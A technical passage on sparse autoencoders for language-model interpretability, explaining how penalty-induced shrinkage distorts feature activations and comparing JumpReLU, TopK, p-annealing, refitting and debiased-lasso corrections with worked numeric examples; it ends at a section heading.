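The penalty is now the same for an activation of 10 as for an activation of 0.5. For an isolated feature with activation $a$, leaving it out adds $a^2$ to the squared error and removes a penalty of $\lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Values of $\lambda$ therefore can't be compared directly across designs. A threshold of 0.4 requires $\lambda = 0.8$ with an L1 penalty but $\lambda = 0.16$ here.

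The count has no slope, which was the original reason for using the L1 norm. On almost any single input, moving the threshold slightly changes nothing. But over many inputs, a few values always lie close to the threshold, so the average loss does change smoothly. If $z_i$ is the encoder's value for feature $i$ before the threshold and $p_i$ is its probability density, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

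The expectation on the right measures how much the reconstruction error rises when a value at the threshold is set to zero, and $\lambda$ is how much the penalty falls. Training estimates the slope from the inputs whose $z_i$ falls in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. The penalty gives no gradient to any parameter except the thresholds. Values above the threshold do not shrink, because the encoder weights and the decoder learn only to reduce the squared error.

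Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed more accurately than Gated and at least as well as TopK. JumpReLU had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens. These were harder to interpret but made up less than 0.06% of all features.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK removes the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the $k$ largest values that the encoder computes for each token, set the rest to zero and train on the squared error alone. This loss has no term that favors smaller activations, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues used the method to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

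The disadvantage is that every token gets the same number of features, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal. Suppose that $k = 2$ and three perpendicular features have strengths 10, 4 and 1. The weakest gets an activation of zero. On another token, where the other two are absent, the same feature at the same strength gets its full activation of 1, and the remaining slot goes to whichever absent feature has the most interference. Whether ablating the weak feature has any effect therefore depends on which other features are present on the token. BatchTopK relaxes this by letting a complicated token have more of the batch's active features than a simple one.

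Gao and colleagues also found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying a TopK or JumpReLU cutoff sometimes worked better than training with a strong L1 penalty at similar sparsity. This also reduces shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an isolated feature's activation shrinks by only 0.05, and the cutoff provides the sparsity that the weak penalty doesn't.

### Penalties that flatten for large values

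A penalty can also depend on magnitude but grow more slowly once a feature is clearly on. Karvonen and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with $\lambda \sum_i f_i^{\,p}$, which equals the L1 penalty at $p = 1$ and approaches $\lambda$ times the number of active features as $p$ approaches zero. The slope for each feature is $\lambda p f^{p-1}$. With squared-error loss, an isolated feature falls short by half that slope, so for $p < 1$ the shortfall shrinks as the feature gets stronger.

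Training with a low $p$ from the start tends to get stuck in poor solutions. p-annealing therefore begins with $p = 1$ and gradually lowers it to 0.2, while adjusting $\lambda$ to prevent sudden changes in the penalty's strength. On the chess and Othello models, p-annealing and Gated training both reduced shrinkage substantially compared with a constant L1 penalty. The two were about equally good at finding features that match properties of the board, but p-annealing needed less computation.

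The table compares the designs for one isolated feature, with each $\lambda$ set so that the feature switches on at a strength of 0.4. The p-annealing column uses the final value $p = 0.2$ and the squared-error loss.

| True coefficient | L1 | Gated or JumpReLU | p-annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 9.997 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

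A feature of strength 0.5 loses 80% under L1 and about 7% under p-annealing. At 0.3, all of the designs miss it.

### The adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that such fixes treat symptoms. In their view, the underlying problem is the instability of the L1 solution when active directions nearly coincide, and hard cutoffs leave it in place. Their alternative, from 2026, keeps the L1 penalty but gives each feature its own weight $w_i$ and adds a small squared penalty:

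$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i f_i^2$$

The squared penalty makes the best solution unique and limits how fast it can change with $x$. The weights come from the adaptive lasso, a statistical method that penalises a coefficient less if an earlier estimate of it was large. Here, each feature's weight depends on a running average of its activation. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the L1 shrinkage disappears in an idealised version, where the penalty on genuine features fades to zero and the penalty on spurious ones grows without limit. Even then, the squared penalty would shrink activations slightly, by 0.02% for an isolated feature at their setting of $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$.

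The practical version is further from the ideal. To compute $w_i$, it divides the average activation of the top 5% of features by that of feature $i$, takes the square root, and clips the result to between 0.01 and 10. The other 95% of features have averages no higher than that of the top 5%, so their weights are at least about 1, and the L1 penalty on them is at least as strong as it would be with $\lambda_1$ alone.

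The running average also includes tokens on which the feature is off, so it mixes strength with frequency. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 averages 0.001, while a feature with strength 1 on one token in ten averages 0.1. Before the limits apply, the rare feature gets ten times the penalty, even though it is ten times as strong when it is on.

Their measurements on Pythia-70m suggest that some shrinkage remains. With about 128 active features, the adaptive elastic net explained 85.4% of the variance, so without shrinkage the ratio of reconstruction size to input size should be about $\sqrt{0.854} = 0.92$. The actual ratio was 0.876, roughly 5% lower. The same calculation showed no gap for TopK.

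The method kept more features in use than TopK. At the same sparsity, 3% of its features never activated, compared with 12% for TopK, and on Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 39% and 80%. But on Llama it explained only 47% of the variance, compared with 66% for TopK. TopK is therefore the better choice for a study that depends on the sizes of activations, unless TopK fails to learn the concept being studied.

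### What magnitude error remains

Removing the penalty does not close the amortisation gap, the difference between the activations the encoder computes and the best sparse ones. A one-step encoder still cannot perfectly separate more features than there are dimensions. Adding a gate, a threshold or a TopK rule does not help, because it only selects which of the encoder's values to keep. In the earlier example of five directions in a plane, a JumpReLU encoder that projects onto the feature directions would give two active neighbours activations of 1.31 instead of 1. Training can find better encoder weights than these, but it cannot remove the interference for every combination of features.

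O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap by giving several methods the true feature directions in synthetic data. Correlation with the true values was highest when the coefficients started from the encoder's output and were then optimised separately for each input. The gap between encoders with and without a hidden layer grew in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features per input. Correlation does not change when all of a feature's activations are too low by the same factor, so such a gap is not simply shrinkage. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK or JumpReLU, so the typical size of the gap in these designs is unclear.

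They also trained an encoder with a hidden layer on GPT-2. A language model wrote explanations of its features, and these predicted activations better than explanations of standard features did, with median scores of 0.83 and about 0.6. This weakens the worry that a stronger encoder must find less interpretable features, but it does not show that GPT-2 uses the features this encoder found.

Evidence from TopK autoencoders fits the theory. When Gao and colleagues kept the same features active and re-estimated their strengths, the activations did not rise on average, but the reconstruction still improved noticeably. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average and still matter for a particular feature on a particular token.

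Regression dilution also remains after the penalty is removed, but a threshold can make it much smaller. In the earlier example, interference more than halved the activation of a feature with strength 3 that occurred on 0.1% of tokens. Most of that loss came from the tokens where the feature was absent. If a threshold blocks the interference on those tokens, the best weight depends only on the tokens where the feature is present, and it rises from 0.47 to $9/9.01$, or 0.999. This benefit disappears for a feature no stronger than the interference, because no threshold can separate the two.

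Cutoffs can also hide features that are present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines what happens to the features on a noun when an adjective precedes it. Typically between 20% and 60% of them switched off, although the adjective was compatible with the noun. Among the switched-off features in Gemma 3 270M that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had encoder values within one threshold of zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative values. Some of these features may still have been weakly present, but others may have gone, since an absent feature also produces a value near zero.

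### Which designs researchers use now

JumpReLU is the standard activation function in Google DeepMind's large public collections of sparse autoencoders. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2, which together have over 30 million features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists JumpReLU for a separate cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B.

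According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training penalized the number of active features and features that fire too often, but not the strength of activations. However, it also used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains nested subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, and this can distort magnitudes in a different way. Suppose that two features with cosine 0.5 are both active at strength 1, and that the loss adds the squared error of the first feature alone to that of both together. The activations that minimize this loss are 1.29 and 0.86. The first feature is too strong because it partly compensates for the absence of the second in the smaller subset. This is a simplified calculation, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in Gemma Scope 2.

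The clinical-triage study, Munigety's ablations of GPT-2, and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* by Miao, Cho and Ungar, all from 2026, still used autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. Miao, Cho and Ungar wanted to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They selected 300 features and removed them one at a time from the reconstruction. This changed calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, while their own method, which trains a small network on the model's activations, reduced it by more than 15 points. They conclude that individual features have negligible causal effects and that information about correctness is spread across many of them. The main text does not mention a correction for shrinkage.

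Shrinkage alone probably does not explain such a small average. If the response is linear, ablation measures the fraction $f/a$ of the true effect, so the penalty would have to remove almost 99% of a feature's strength to make an effect of one percentage point measure as 0.0125. Effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average, but half of the features had effects between about $-0.005$ and 0.028 points, which are also tiny.

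The next step of the study is more vulnerable to shrinkage. Miao and colleagues ranked features by the effect of ablating them and steered with the top 50 to 300. This did not improve accuracy or calibration and often made them worse. Since shrinkage can make the ranking wrong, they may have steered with the wrong features. The failure is therefore weaker evidence that no small set of features would work.

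### When to skip a shrinkage correction

Readers should first check which values the training loss penalises. They can skip a correction for L1 shrinkage if the loss does not penalise the size of the activations used for reconstruction, as in Gated, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, and in JumpReLU autoencoders trained with a count penalty. A Gated autoencoder does have an L1 penalty, but applies it only to the gate. The name of the activation function is not enough to decide whether a correction is needed, because a JumpReLU encoder with an L1 penalty on its output would still learn to make that output too small.

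For an L1 autoencoder, the correction may still be too small to matter. If $\lambda/2$ is 0.05 in the form of the loss used here, an isolated feature with a measured activation of 5 has lost about 1% of its original value, while one with a measured activation of 0.1 has lost a third. Overlapping features can lose more or less, so a conclusion that depends on a close comparison between two features needs a direct check.

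When a sparse autoencoder is trained without a magnitude penalty, the more urgent check is on tokens where the feature's activation is zero. If ablating the feature had no effect on those tokens, the encoder's value before the cutoff shows whether the feature fell just short of the cutoff. If it did, adding or subtracting a fixed amount of the feature's direction tests whether the output responds to that direction, without relying on the activation.

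## Refitting magnitudes after the features are chosen

Researchers who have an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty can keep the features it activates and re-estimate their strengths without the penalty. Statisticians call this refitting. It takes much less compute than training a new autoencoder, and it removes shrinkage when the encoder has activated the right features. But it cannot recover a feature that the encoder failed to activate, and it enlarges features that the encoder activated incorrectly.

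### Selecting with the lasso, then dropping the penalty

Refitting exists because a single $\lambda$ controls both which predictors the lasso keeps and how much it shrinks their coefficients. Bühlmann and Meier point out that when most predictors are irrelevant, the lasso needs a large penalty to remove them, which also shrinks the important coefficients. A smaller penalty shrinks them less but can let in irrelevant predictors. Meinshausen (2007) notes that the lasso selects many noise variables when researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which measures how well the model predicts held-out data.

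The solution is to use the lasso only to choose the predictors and then run ordinary least squares on those. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, analyse this two-stage estimator, the post-lasso. For an activation vector $x$ with support $A$, it is

$$\tilde f_A = \arg\min_{c}\ \|x - b - D_A c\|_2^2 = G^{-1} D_A^\top (x - b)$$

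where $D_A$ again contains the active directions and $G = D_A^\top D_A$ their cosines. All other activations stay at zero.

Lederer (2013), in *Trust, but verify*, worked out exactly how far apart the two estimates are. With positive activations and the loss used here, his result amounts to

$$\tilde f_A - f_A = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

The right-hand side is the earlier formula for the shortfall, which required the correct support and no noise. The difference between the refit and the lasso equals this expression even when those conditions fail, so the refit adds the same correction whether or not the active features are really present.

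The relaxed lasso applies only part of the correction. glmnet's *The Relaxed Lasso*, a guide to a software package for fitting the lasso, defines it as a weighted average of the two estimates:

$$f^{(\phi)} = \phi f + (1 - \phi)\tilde f, \qquad 0 \le \phi \le 1$$

We can choose $\phi$ by cross-validation. For perpendicular features above the threshold, the formula gives an activation of $a - \phi\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, a feature with true coefficient 1 gets an activation of 0.6 at $\phi = 1$, 0.8 at $\phi = 0.5$ and 1 at $\phi = 0$. Meinshausen's original version also covers the range from soft to hard thresholding when the predictors are perpendicular.

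### When refitting helps and when it overfits

Refitting gives up one benefit of shrinkage. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) explains that shrinkage adds bias but can reduce variance, which is most useful when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Suppose that $\lambda/2$ is 0.4 and that noise gives an absent feature a projection of 0.5. The lasso estimates its activation as 0.1, which is nearly right, but the refit raises this to 0.5. For a feature present at strength 1, the refit corrects the activation from 0.6 to 1. If we ignore noise in the present features, refitting has a lower total squared error only if fewer than two of the selected features are absent for every three that are present.

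Belloni and Chernozhukov studied the general case, in which $k$ of the $m$ predictors matter and each of the $n$ observations has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The lasso's error in reconstructing the noise-free signal is of order $\sigma\sqrt{k \log m / n}$. Under their conditions, the post-lasso does no worse than this, even if the lasso omits some relevant predictors, because those have relatively small coefficients. If the lasso selects exactly the right predictors, the post-lasso's error falls to order $\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$. For an autoencoder with 131,072 features, $\sqrt{\log m}$ is about 3.4, so the gain could be substantial, although these rates leave out constants.

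Sparse autoencoders can't meet the conditions for their guarantee of finding exactly the right predictors. The guarantee requires true coefficients well above zero and absolute cosines between predictors below $1/(5k)$, which is 0.002 for $k = 100$ active features. But when there are far more directions than dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ or more, which is 0.02 for $n = 2{,}500$ dimensions. An encoder may still choose features well on most inputs, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

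Lederer ran simulations with 1,000 predictors to see what happens when selection is imperfect. The table shows four of his settings. The cosines are approximate values implied by how he generated the predictors.

| Observations | Relevant predictors | Typical cosine | Predictors selected | Prediction error, lasso → refit | Coefficient error, lasso → refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.0029 → 0.0003 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
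| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.00095 → 0.00085 | 0.040 → 0.042 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 | 49 | 0.0057 → 0.0053 | 0.73 → 0.97 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.99 | 63 | 0.051 → 0.057 | 2.19 → 3.51 |

In the last setting, Lederer's refitted coefficients were further from the truth than all-zero coefficients, which would have had an error of 2.68. The two middle settings are a more useful warning for interpretability, because refitting improved the predictions but made the coefficients less accurate. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can measure the reconstruction error but not the coefficient error, so a better reconstruction after refitting doesn't prove that the activations are closer to the true coefficients.

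The bottom two settings are harsher than most autoencoders because their predictors are nearly parallel. But their ratio of selected predictors to observations, about one half, can occur in practice. In the clinical-triage study by Basu and colleagues, the average number of active features was 41% of the number of dimensions.

Lederer proposes a check that uses only known quantities. For an autoencoder, this means solving $Gz = \mathbf{1}$ and counting the negative entries of $z$, which belong to features whose activations the refit would lower. In his simulations, he refitted to estimate coefficients only if at most 20% of the entries were negative, and to make predictions only if at most 40% were. This rule usually performed nearly as well as the better of the original and refitted estimates. But it can be too cautious. In the earlier example with three overlapping directions, one of the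 three entries is negative, yet refitting would recover all three coefficients exactly.

Belloni and Chernozhukov reduce the problem by discarding small coefficients before they refit. They discard as many as they can while keeping the fit at least as good as the lasso's. In simulations with 500 predictors and 100 observations, this worked better than the plain post-lasso whenever the lasso had selected many predictors. The equivalent for an autoencoder is to drop the weakest activations first, since false ones are likely to be among them.

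### Three ways to refit an autoencoder

The coarsest correction divides every activation by the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$. Computing $\gamma$ takes one pass over a sample of activation vectors and no training. The offset $b$ can hide shrinkage in $\gamma$, so it is better to subtract $b$ from both the inputs and the reconstructions first.

A finer correction gives each feature its own factor $r_i$ and trains the factors on squared error alone, with the encoder frozen. (Latent Scaling computes similar factors for the two models in a crosscoder.) For a feature that is perpendicular to the others and has a constant shortfall $s$, the best factor is

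$$r = 1 + s\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[f]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}$$

Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 1 on half of the inputs where it is active and 4 on the rest, and $s$ is 0.4. Its activations are then 0.6 and 3.6, and the correction factor $r$ is 1.13. Multiplying by $r$ gives 0.68 and 4.05, so the strong activation is about right but the weak one is still about a third too low. Adding a learned shift to each active feature solves this, because a factor of 1 and a shift of 0.4 give exactly 1 and 4.

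The finest correction solves a separate least-squares problem for every input. Gao and colleagues used the following procedure to test for shrinkage:

1. Run the encoder on $x$ and record the support $A$. Optionally, drop the weakest activations.
2. Start with $c = f_A$ and compute the reconstruction error $e = x - b - D_A c$.
3. Replace $c$ with $\max(c + \eta D_A^\top e,\ 0)$, where the step size $\eta$ is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $G$.
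4. Recompute $e$ and repeat step 3 until $c$ stops changing. Use $c$ as the new activations and leave all other features at zero.

Step 3 moves the activations in the direction that reduces the squared error and resets any negative value to zero, so it can remove features from the support but not add them. If there is no noise, $A$ includes every feature that is present, and no active direction is a combination of the others, the refit recovers the true coefficients exactly, even if $A$ also includes absent features. In the variant of the three-direction example where the middle feature was absent but had an activation of 0.286, the refit returns it to zero and raises the outer two to 1.

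Refitting adds little computation. With 100 active features, 2,304 dimensions and 131,072 features in total, one repetition takes about 0.46 million multiplications, so 50 repetitions take 23 million, compared with about 300 million for the encoder itself. But researchers have to store the original activation vector and repeat the procedure for every token they study.

Refitting the magnitudes for each input keeps only the encoder's choice of features, so it can also correct errors unrelated to the penalty, such as regression dilution. A learned factor can't remove regression dilution, because the diluted activation already minimises the average squared error.

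### What refitting has achieved in practice

Wright and Sharkey tried several versions of the per-feature correction on their Pythia-70m autoencoders. They measured squared error and the perplexity gap. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and the gap is how much it rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. These are the average reductions across layers:

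| Parameters trained without the penalty | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Factors and the offset $b$ | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Factors, $b$ and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Original autoencoder, trained further with the penalty | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The factors alone provided about two thirds of the improvement. Most versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, far fewer than the original training used. When Wright and Sharkey let the encoder train as well, many more features became active, because the penalty no longer kept weak activations at zero.

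Training the decoder directions is a disadvantage for causal experiments because it changes what a feature refers to. The new directions had an average cosine of 0.983 with the old ones, an angle of about 11°, and weak but frequent features rotated the most. A researcher who has already interpreted a feature would need to check that the interpretation still applies. Even with trained directions, three quarters of the perplexity gap remained, so incorrect magnitudes were only a modest part of the problem with the reconstructions.

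Refitting the magnitudes for each input measures shrinkage more directly. In Gao and colleagues' test, refitting raised activations on average in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders. It also improved the model's next-token predictions with both designs, but closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

Bal repeated the test in 2026 on a synthetic model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, using autoencoders with about four active features per input. Refitting reduced the squared error by 91.2% for the L1 autoencoder and by 64.8% for TopK, but activations rose only in the L1 autoencoder. The average change in activations is therefore a better sign of shrinkage than the drop in error.

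These drops are large partly because the model is small. Four free coefficients can absorb about half of any random error in eight dimensions, whereas 100 coefficients in 2,304 dimensions can absorb only about 4%. Bal's figures also illustrate Lederer's warning about good reconstructions. Applying the percentage drops to the average errors Bal reports for these settings implies that the refitted L1 autoencoder had about a third of the reconstruction error of the refitted TopK one. But on average its directions matched only 77% of the features that the synthetic model represented well, while TopK's matched all of them.

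### Biased directions

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether correcting magnitudes is enough to match Gated autoencoders. They took L1 autoencoders trained on the one-layer model GELU-1L, froze all encoder and decoder directions, and learned a rescaling factor and a shift for each feature. This "rescale and shift" autoencoder has the same architecture as a Gated autoencoder, so any remaining difference in performance must come from the directions or from which features are active. The correction removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated autoencoders trained from scratch. They concluded that Gated training also learns better directions.

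The penalty can distort directions by rewarding the autoencoder for merging features that often occur together. Refitting a merged feature gives an accurate strength for the mixture. Ablating the feature removes the whole mixture, and the researcher may attribute the effect to only one of the concepts in it.

A further experiment by Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggests that autoencoders trained with a weaker penalty are better for refitting. They ignored the encoders and used an iterative algorithm to select features from each decoder's directions and set their strengths. Limited to 10 features per input, the algorithm reconstructed better with directions from autoencoders trained with about 100 active features than with those from autoencoders trained with about 10. They caution that this could be an artifact, since standard autoencoders tend to have many barely active features that inflate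 the count.

### Restoring the length of the reconstruction

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarises an experiment by Gurnee on GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced activations in the residual stream with their reconstructions and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence. The change was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as when he moved the activations the same distance in random directions. Stretching each reconstruction to the length of the original activation vector made the change slightly larger, which might seem to show that correcting magnitudes is useless.

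Stretching a reconstruction to its input's length differs from dividing by $\gamma$, because even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than its input. In the earlier example, an unbiased autoencoder's reconstructions have 65% of the squared length of their inputs. Stretching multiplies them by 1.24, although the best factor is 1, and this raises the squared error from 35% to 39%. Gurnee gives the same explanation, that the stretched reconstructions are further from the originals.

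Gurnee also shortened the original activation vectors to the length of their reconstructions, which had almost no effect. This rules out a uniform loss of length as the cause of the disturbance. The result is expected in GPT-2, which normalises the vector before each later component uses it. Uneven shrinkage, however, changes the vector's direction, and he did not test correcting individual features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that later studies found the gap between reconstruction errors and random perturbations disappears with a different baseline, so the errors may not be as unusual as they first seemed.

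### Errors in the support

Refitting takes the encoder's choice of features as given. If the encoder misses a feature that is present, least squares assigns part of the missing strength to overlapping features. Suppose two features with cosine 0.5 have true coefficients of 1 and 0.25, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The lasso sets the weak one to zero and gives the strong one an activation of 0.725. Refitting raises it to 1.125, which is closer to the truth but too high. If the encoder had instead missed a feature with a coefficient of 2, refitting would give the remaining feature an activation of 2, twice its true coefficient.

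An autoencoder can miss a strong feature that a lasso solver would select here, because the autoencoder's dictionary may not contain it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the reconstruction error, and that larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The error is therefore not the independent noise that post-lasso theory assumes, and part of it may end up in the refitted activations.

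Feature absorption can also cause a strong feature to be missing. Chanin and colleagues, whose results Bal summarises, found features that fail to activate on inputs where their concept is plainly present, because a more specific feature has taken over their role. For example, suppose the "city" and "Paris" features have perpendicular true directions and are both present at strength 1 in a text about Paris. The autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning a "Paris" direction that already includes "city" and leaving the "city" feature off. Refitting keeps "city" at zero, so ablating it on this text still has no effect. Refitting also makes ablation of the "Paris" feature more complete, but that ablation removes both concepts. According to Chanin and colleagues, changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity does not solve the problem.

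The number of active features can also be wrong for the whole autoencoder. In Bal's synthetic model, each input contained an average of 1.6 of the 32 features. When Bal raised $k$, the number of active features in the TopK autoencoder, from 4 to 13, the squared error fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003, but the share of well-represented features with a matching direction fell from 100% to 11%. Refitting cannot help at $k = 13$, because with 13 active directions in 8 dimensions, infinitely many combinations of strengths fit equally well.

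If $k$ is too small, letting more features through after training is not enough. Gao and colleagues found that reconstructions improved slightly when they used a few more features than in training, but became substantially worse beyond that. They interpret this as overfitting to the value of $k$. Training on several values of $k$ at once largely prevented it.

Opposite features cause another kind of support error. This happened in the two cases mentioned earlier, where a direction in Bal's well-trained autoencoder matched a feature almost perfectly, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but never activated for it. In both cases, the synthetic model had placed two features in opposite directions along one axis, and the autoencoder had learned one direction for that axis. Bal's similarity measure ignores signs, so the direction counted as a match for both features, but an encoder that allows only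 positive activations can respond to only one of them.

No rescaling can fix this, because any multiple of zero is zero. Steering with a negative sign does work. For one of these features, it changed the intended output 310 times as much as it changed other outputs on average. These cases may be rarer or harder to recognise in language models. When Bal tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, only seven had a direction that passed a looser similarity test, and one of those directions never activated for its concept.

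Researchers can detect many of these failures before refitting by running the encoder on texts known to contain the concept and counting how often the feature activates. If the feature stays at zero on many of these texts, the encoder is failing to select it, and refitting the magnitudes will not fix that.

### Which refit suits which causal question

For the effect of removing a feature on a particular input, or for ranking features on that input, refitting the input separately is the best choice. The correction then reflects which other features are active and how much they overlap. With the refitted activation $\tilde f$, the edit that sets the feature's coefficient to $c$ is

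$$x' = x + (c - \tilde f)\,d$$

Setting $c = 0$ removes the feature completely if $\tilde f$ equals the true coefficient.

For experiments over a large dataset, a learned scale factor and shift for each feature are often more practical. They give better values for clamping a feature, for example at twice its typical strength, and can correct the activations in an attribution graph without refitting magnitudes for each token. They correct each feature only on average, so they may be wrong for a particular combination of active features.

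The global factor suits questions about the whole reconstruction, such as how much performance the model loses when the reconstruction replaces its activations. It is a poor basis for comparing features because it multiplies all of them by the same number. Steering by a fixed amount needs no refit.

In the earlier example of features A and B, refitting recovers the true coefficients, and ablation with those values gives the true effects of 3 and 2.5. Dividing the original experiment's measured effects by $\gamma$ does not recover them. Zero-ablation measured 1.8 and 2.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.815 for this input, so division gives 2.2 and 2.6, which still ranks B above A.

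Dividing the measured effect by $\gamma$ fails when the response has a threshold. In the earlier variant where a behaviour stops only when A's coefficient falls below 0.3, zero-ablation had no effect, and zero divided by $\gamma$ is still zero. Repeating the intervention with a corrected activation would reveal the effect, even if the correction used only the global factor. Subtracting $0.6/0.815 = 0.74$ instead of the reported activation of 0.6 would lower A's coefficient from 1 to 0.26, and the behaviour would stop. The correction therefore has to be applied to the magnitude used in the intervention, and the intervention has to be run again on the model.

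If the response is exactly linear, a researcher could instead multiply each measured effect by $\tilde f/f$ for that feature and input. But the experiment should test linearity, and repeating the ablation takes only one more run of the model. Neither approach provides a valid confidence interval, because refitting treats the support as fixed in advance. This is one reason to consider corrections based on the residual, such as the debiased lasso.

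## The debiased lasso applied to feature activations

In ordinary regression, the debiased lasso uses the residual to correct each coefficient and gives a confidence interval for it. The same formula works on feature activations, and in simple cases it removes shrinkage exactly. But its confidence intervals are not guaranteed to be valid for a single activation vector, because too many features are active at once and the reconstruction error does not behave like random noise. The method is better suited to regressions that relate feature activations to a model's behaviour across many prompts.

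### The correction in ordinary regression

Suppose that a biologist has $n$ samples of cells and wants to relate how fast they produce a vitamin to the activity of $m$ genes, where $m$ is larger than $n$. The model is

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

Each column of $X$ holds the activity of one gene, and $\beta$ holds the true coefficients, $k$ of which are non-zero. The term $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. We assume every column of $X$ has length 1 to keep the formulas short.

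The lasso estimate $\hat\beta$ is too close to zero, so its residual $y - X\hat\beta$ still contains part of each gene's contribution. The debiased lasso measures how much each predictor still correlates with the residual and adds a multiple of that to the estimate:

$$\hat\beta^{d} = \hat\beta + M X^\top (y - X\hat\beta)$$

The matrix $M$ approximates the inverse of $X^\top X$, which for centred predictors contains their correlations. Overlapping predictors all correlate with the same missing contribution, so without $M$ the correction would count that contribution several times.

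Substituting the model for $y$ gives the exact error:

$$\hat\beta^{d} - \beta = M X^\top \varepsilon + (M X^\top X - I)(\beta - \hat\beta)$$

The noise term $MX^\top\varepsilon$ has mean zero, and the remaining term is bias. The bias is the lasso's error $\beta - \hat\beta$ multiplied by a matrix that is close to zero if $M$ is a good approximate inverse, so it is the product of two small quantities. With an exact inverse, the bias would vanish and the estimate would be ordinary least squares, but no exact inverse exists when there are more predictors than samples. *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Zhang and Zhang, 2011) shows that some bias is unavoidable in that case, because the other predictors generally span the whole $n$-dimensional space and no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

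They therefore use a direction that is only nearly perpendicular to the other predictors. They regress predictor $j$ on all the others with another lasso, a step called the nodewise lasso, and keep the residual $z_j$, the part of the predictor that the others do not easily reproduce. The correction to coefficient $j$ is $z_j \cdot (y - X\hat\beta)$ divided by $z_j \cdot x_j$. Van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013) also use the nodewise lasso in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, instead search for the $M$ that adds the least noise while keeping every entry of $MX^\top X - I$ below a chosen limit.

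### The interval and its conditions

If the remaining bias is much smaller than the noise, a 95% confidence interval for coefficient $j$ is

$$\hat\beta^{d}_j \pm 1.96\,\sigma \sqrt{(M X^\top X M^\top)_{jj}}$$

In practice, researchers replace $\sigma$ with an estimate from the data. The interval also applies to coefficients that the lasso set to zero, and it does not require the lasso to have selected the right predictors.

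The debiased lasso requires a linear model whose noise is independent of the predictors. Researchers must compute $M$ from the predictors alone, without using $y$. The predictors must also satisfy a compatibility condition, which excludes cases where a few relevant predictors nearly cancel or where irrelevant ones can nearly replace them. Zhang and Zhang designed the interval mainly for a coefficient chosen in advance.

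The remaining condition is that $k$, the number of non-zero coefficients, must be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}/\log m$, where log is the natural logarithm. *Debiasing the Lasso* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) explains where this limit comes from. A good $M$ leaves entries of about $\sqrt{\log m/n}$ in $MX^\top X - I$, and the lasso's errors add up to about $k\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. Their product, $\sigma k \log m/\sqrt{n}$, has to be small compared with the noise, which is about $\sigma$. The interval therefore requires far fewer non-zero coefficients than accurate estimation with the plain lasso, which only requires $k$ to be much smaller than $n/\log m$.

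### Treating one activation vector as a regression

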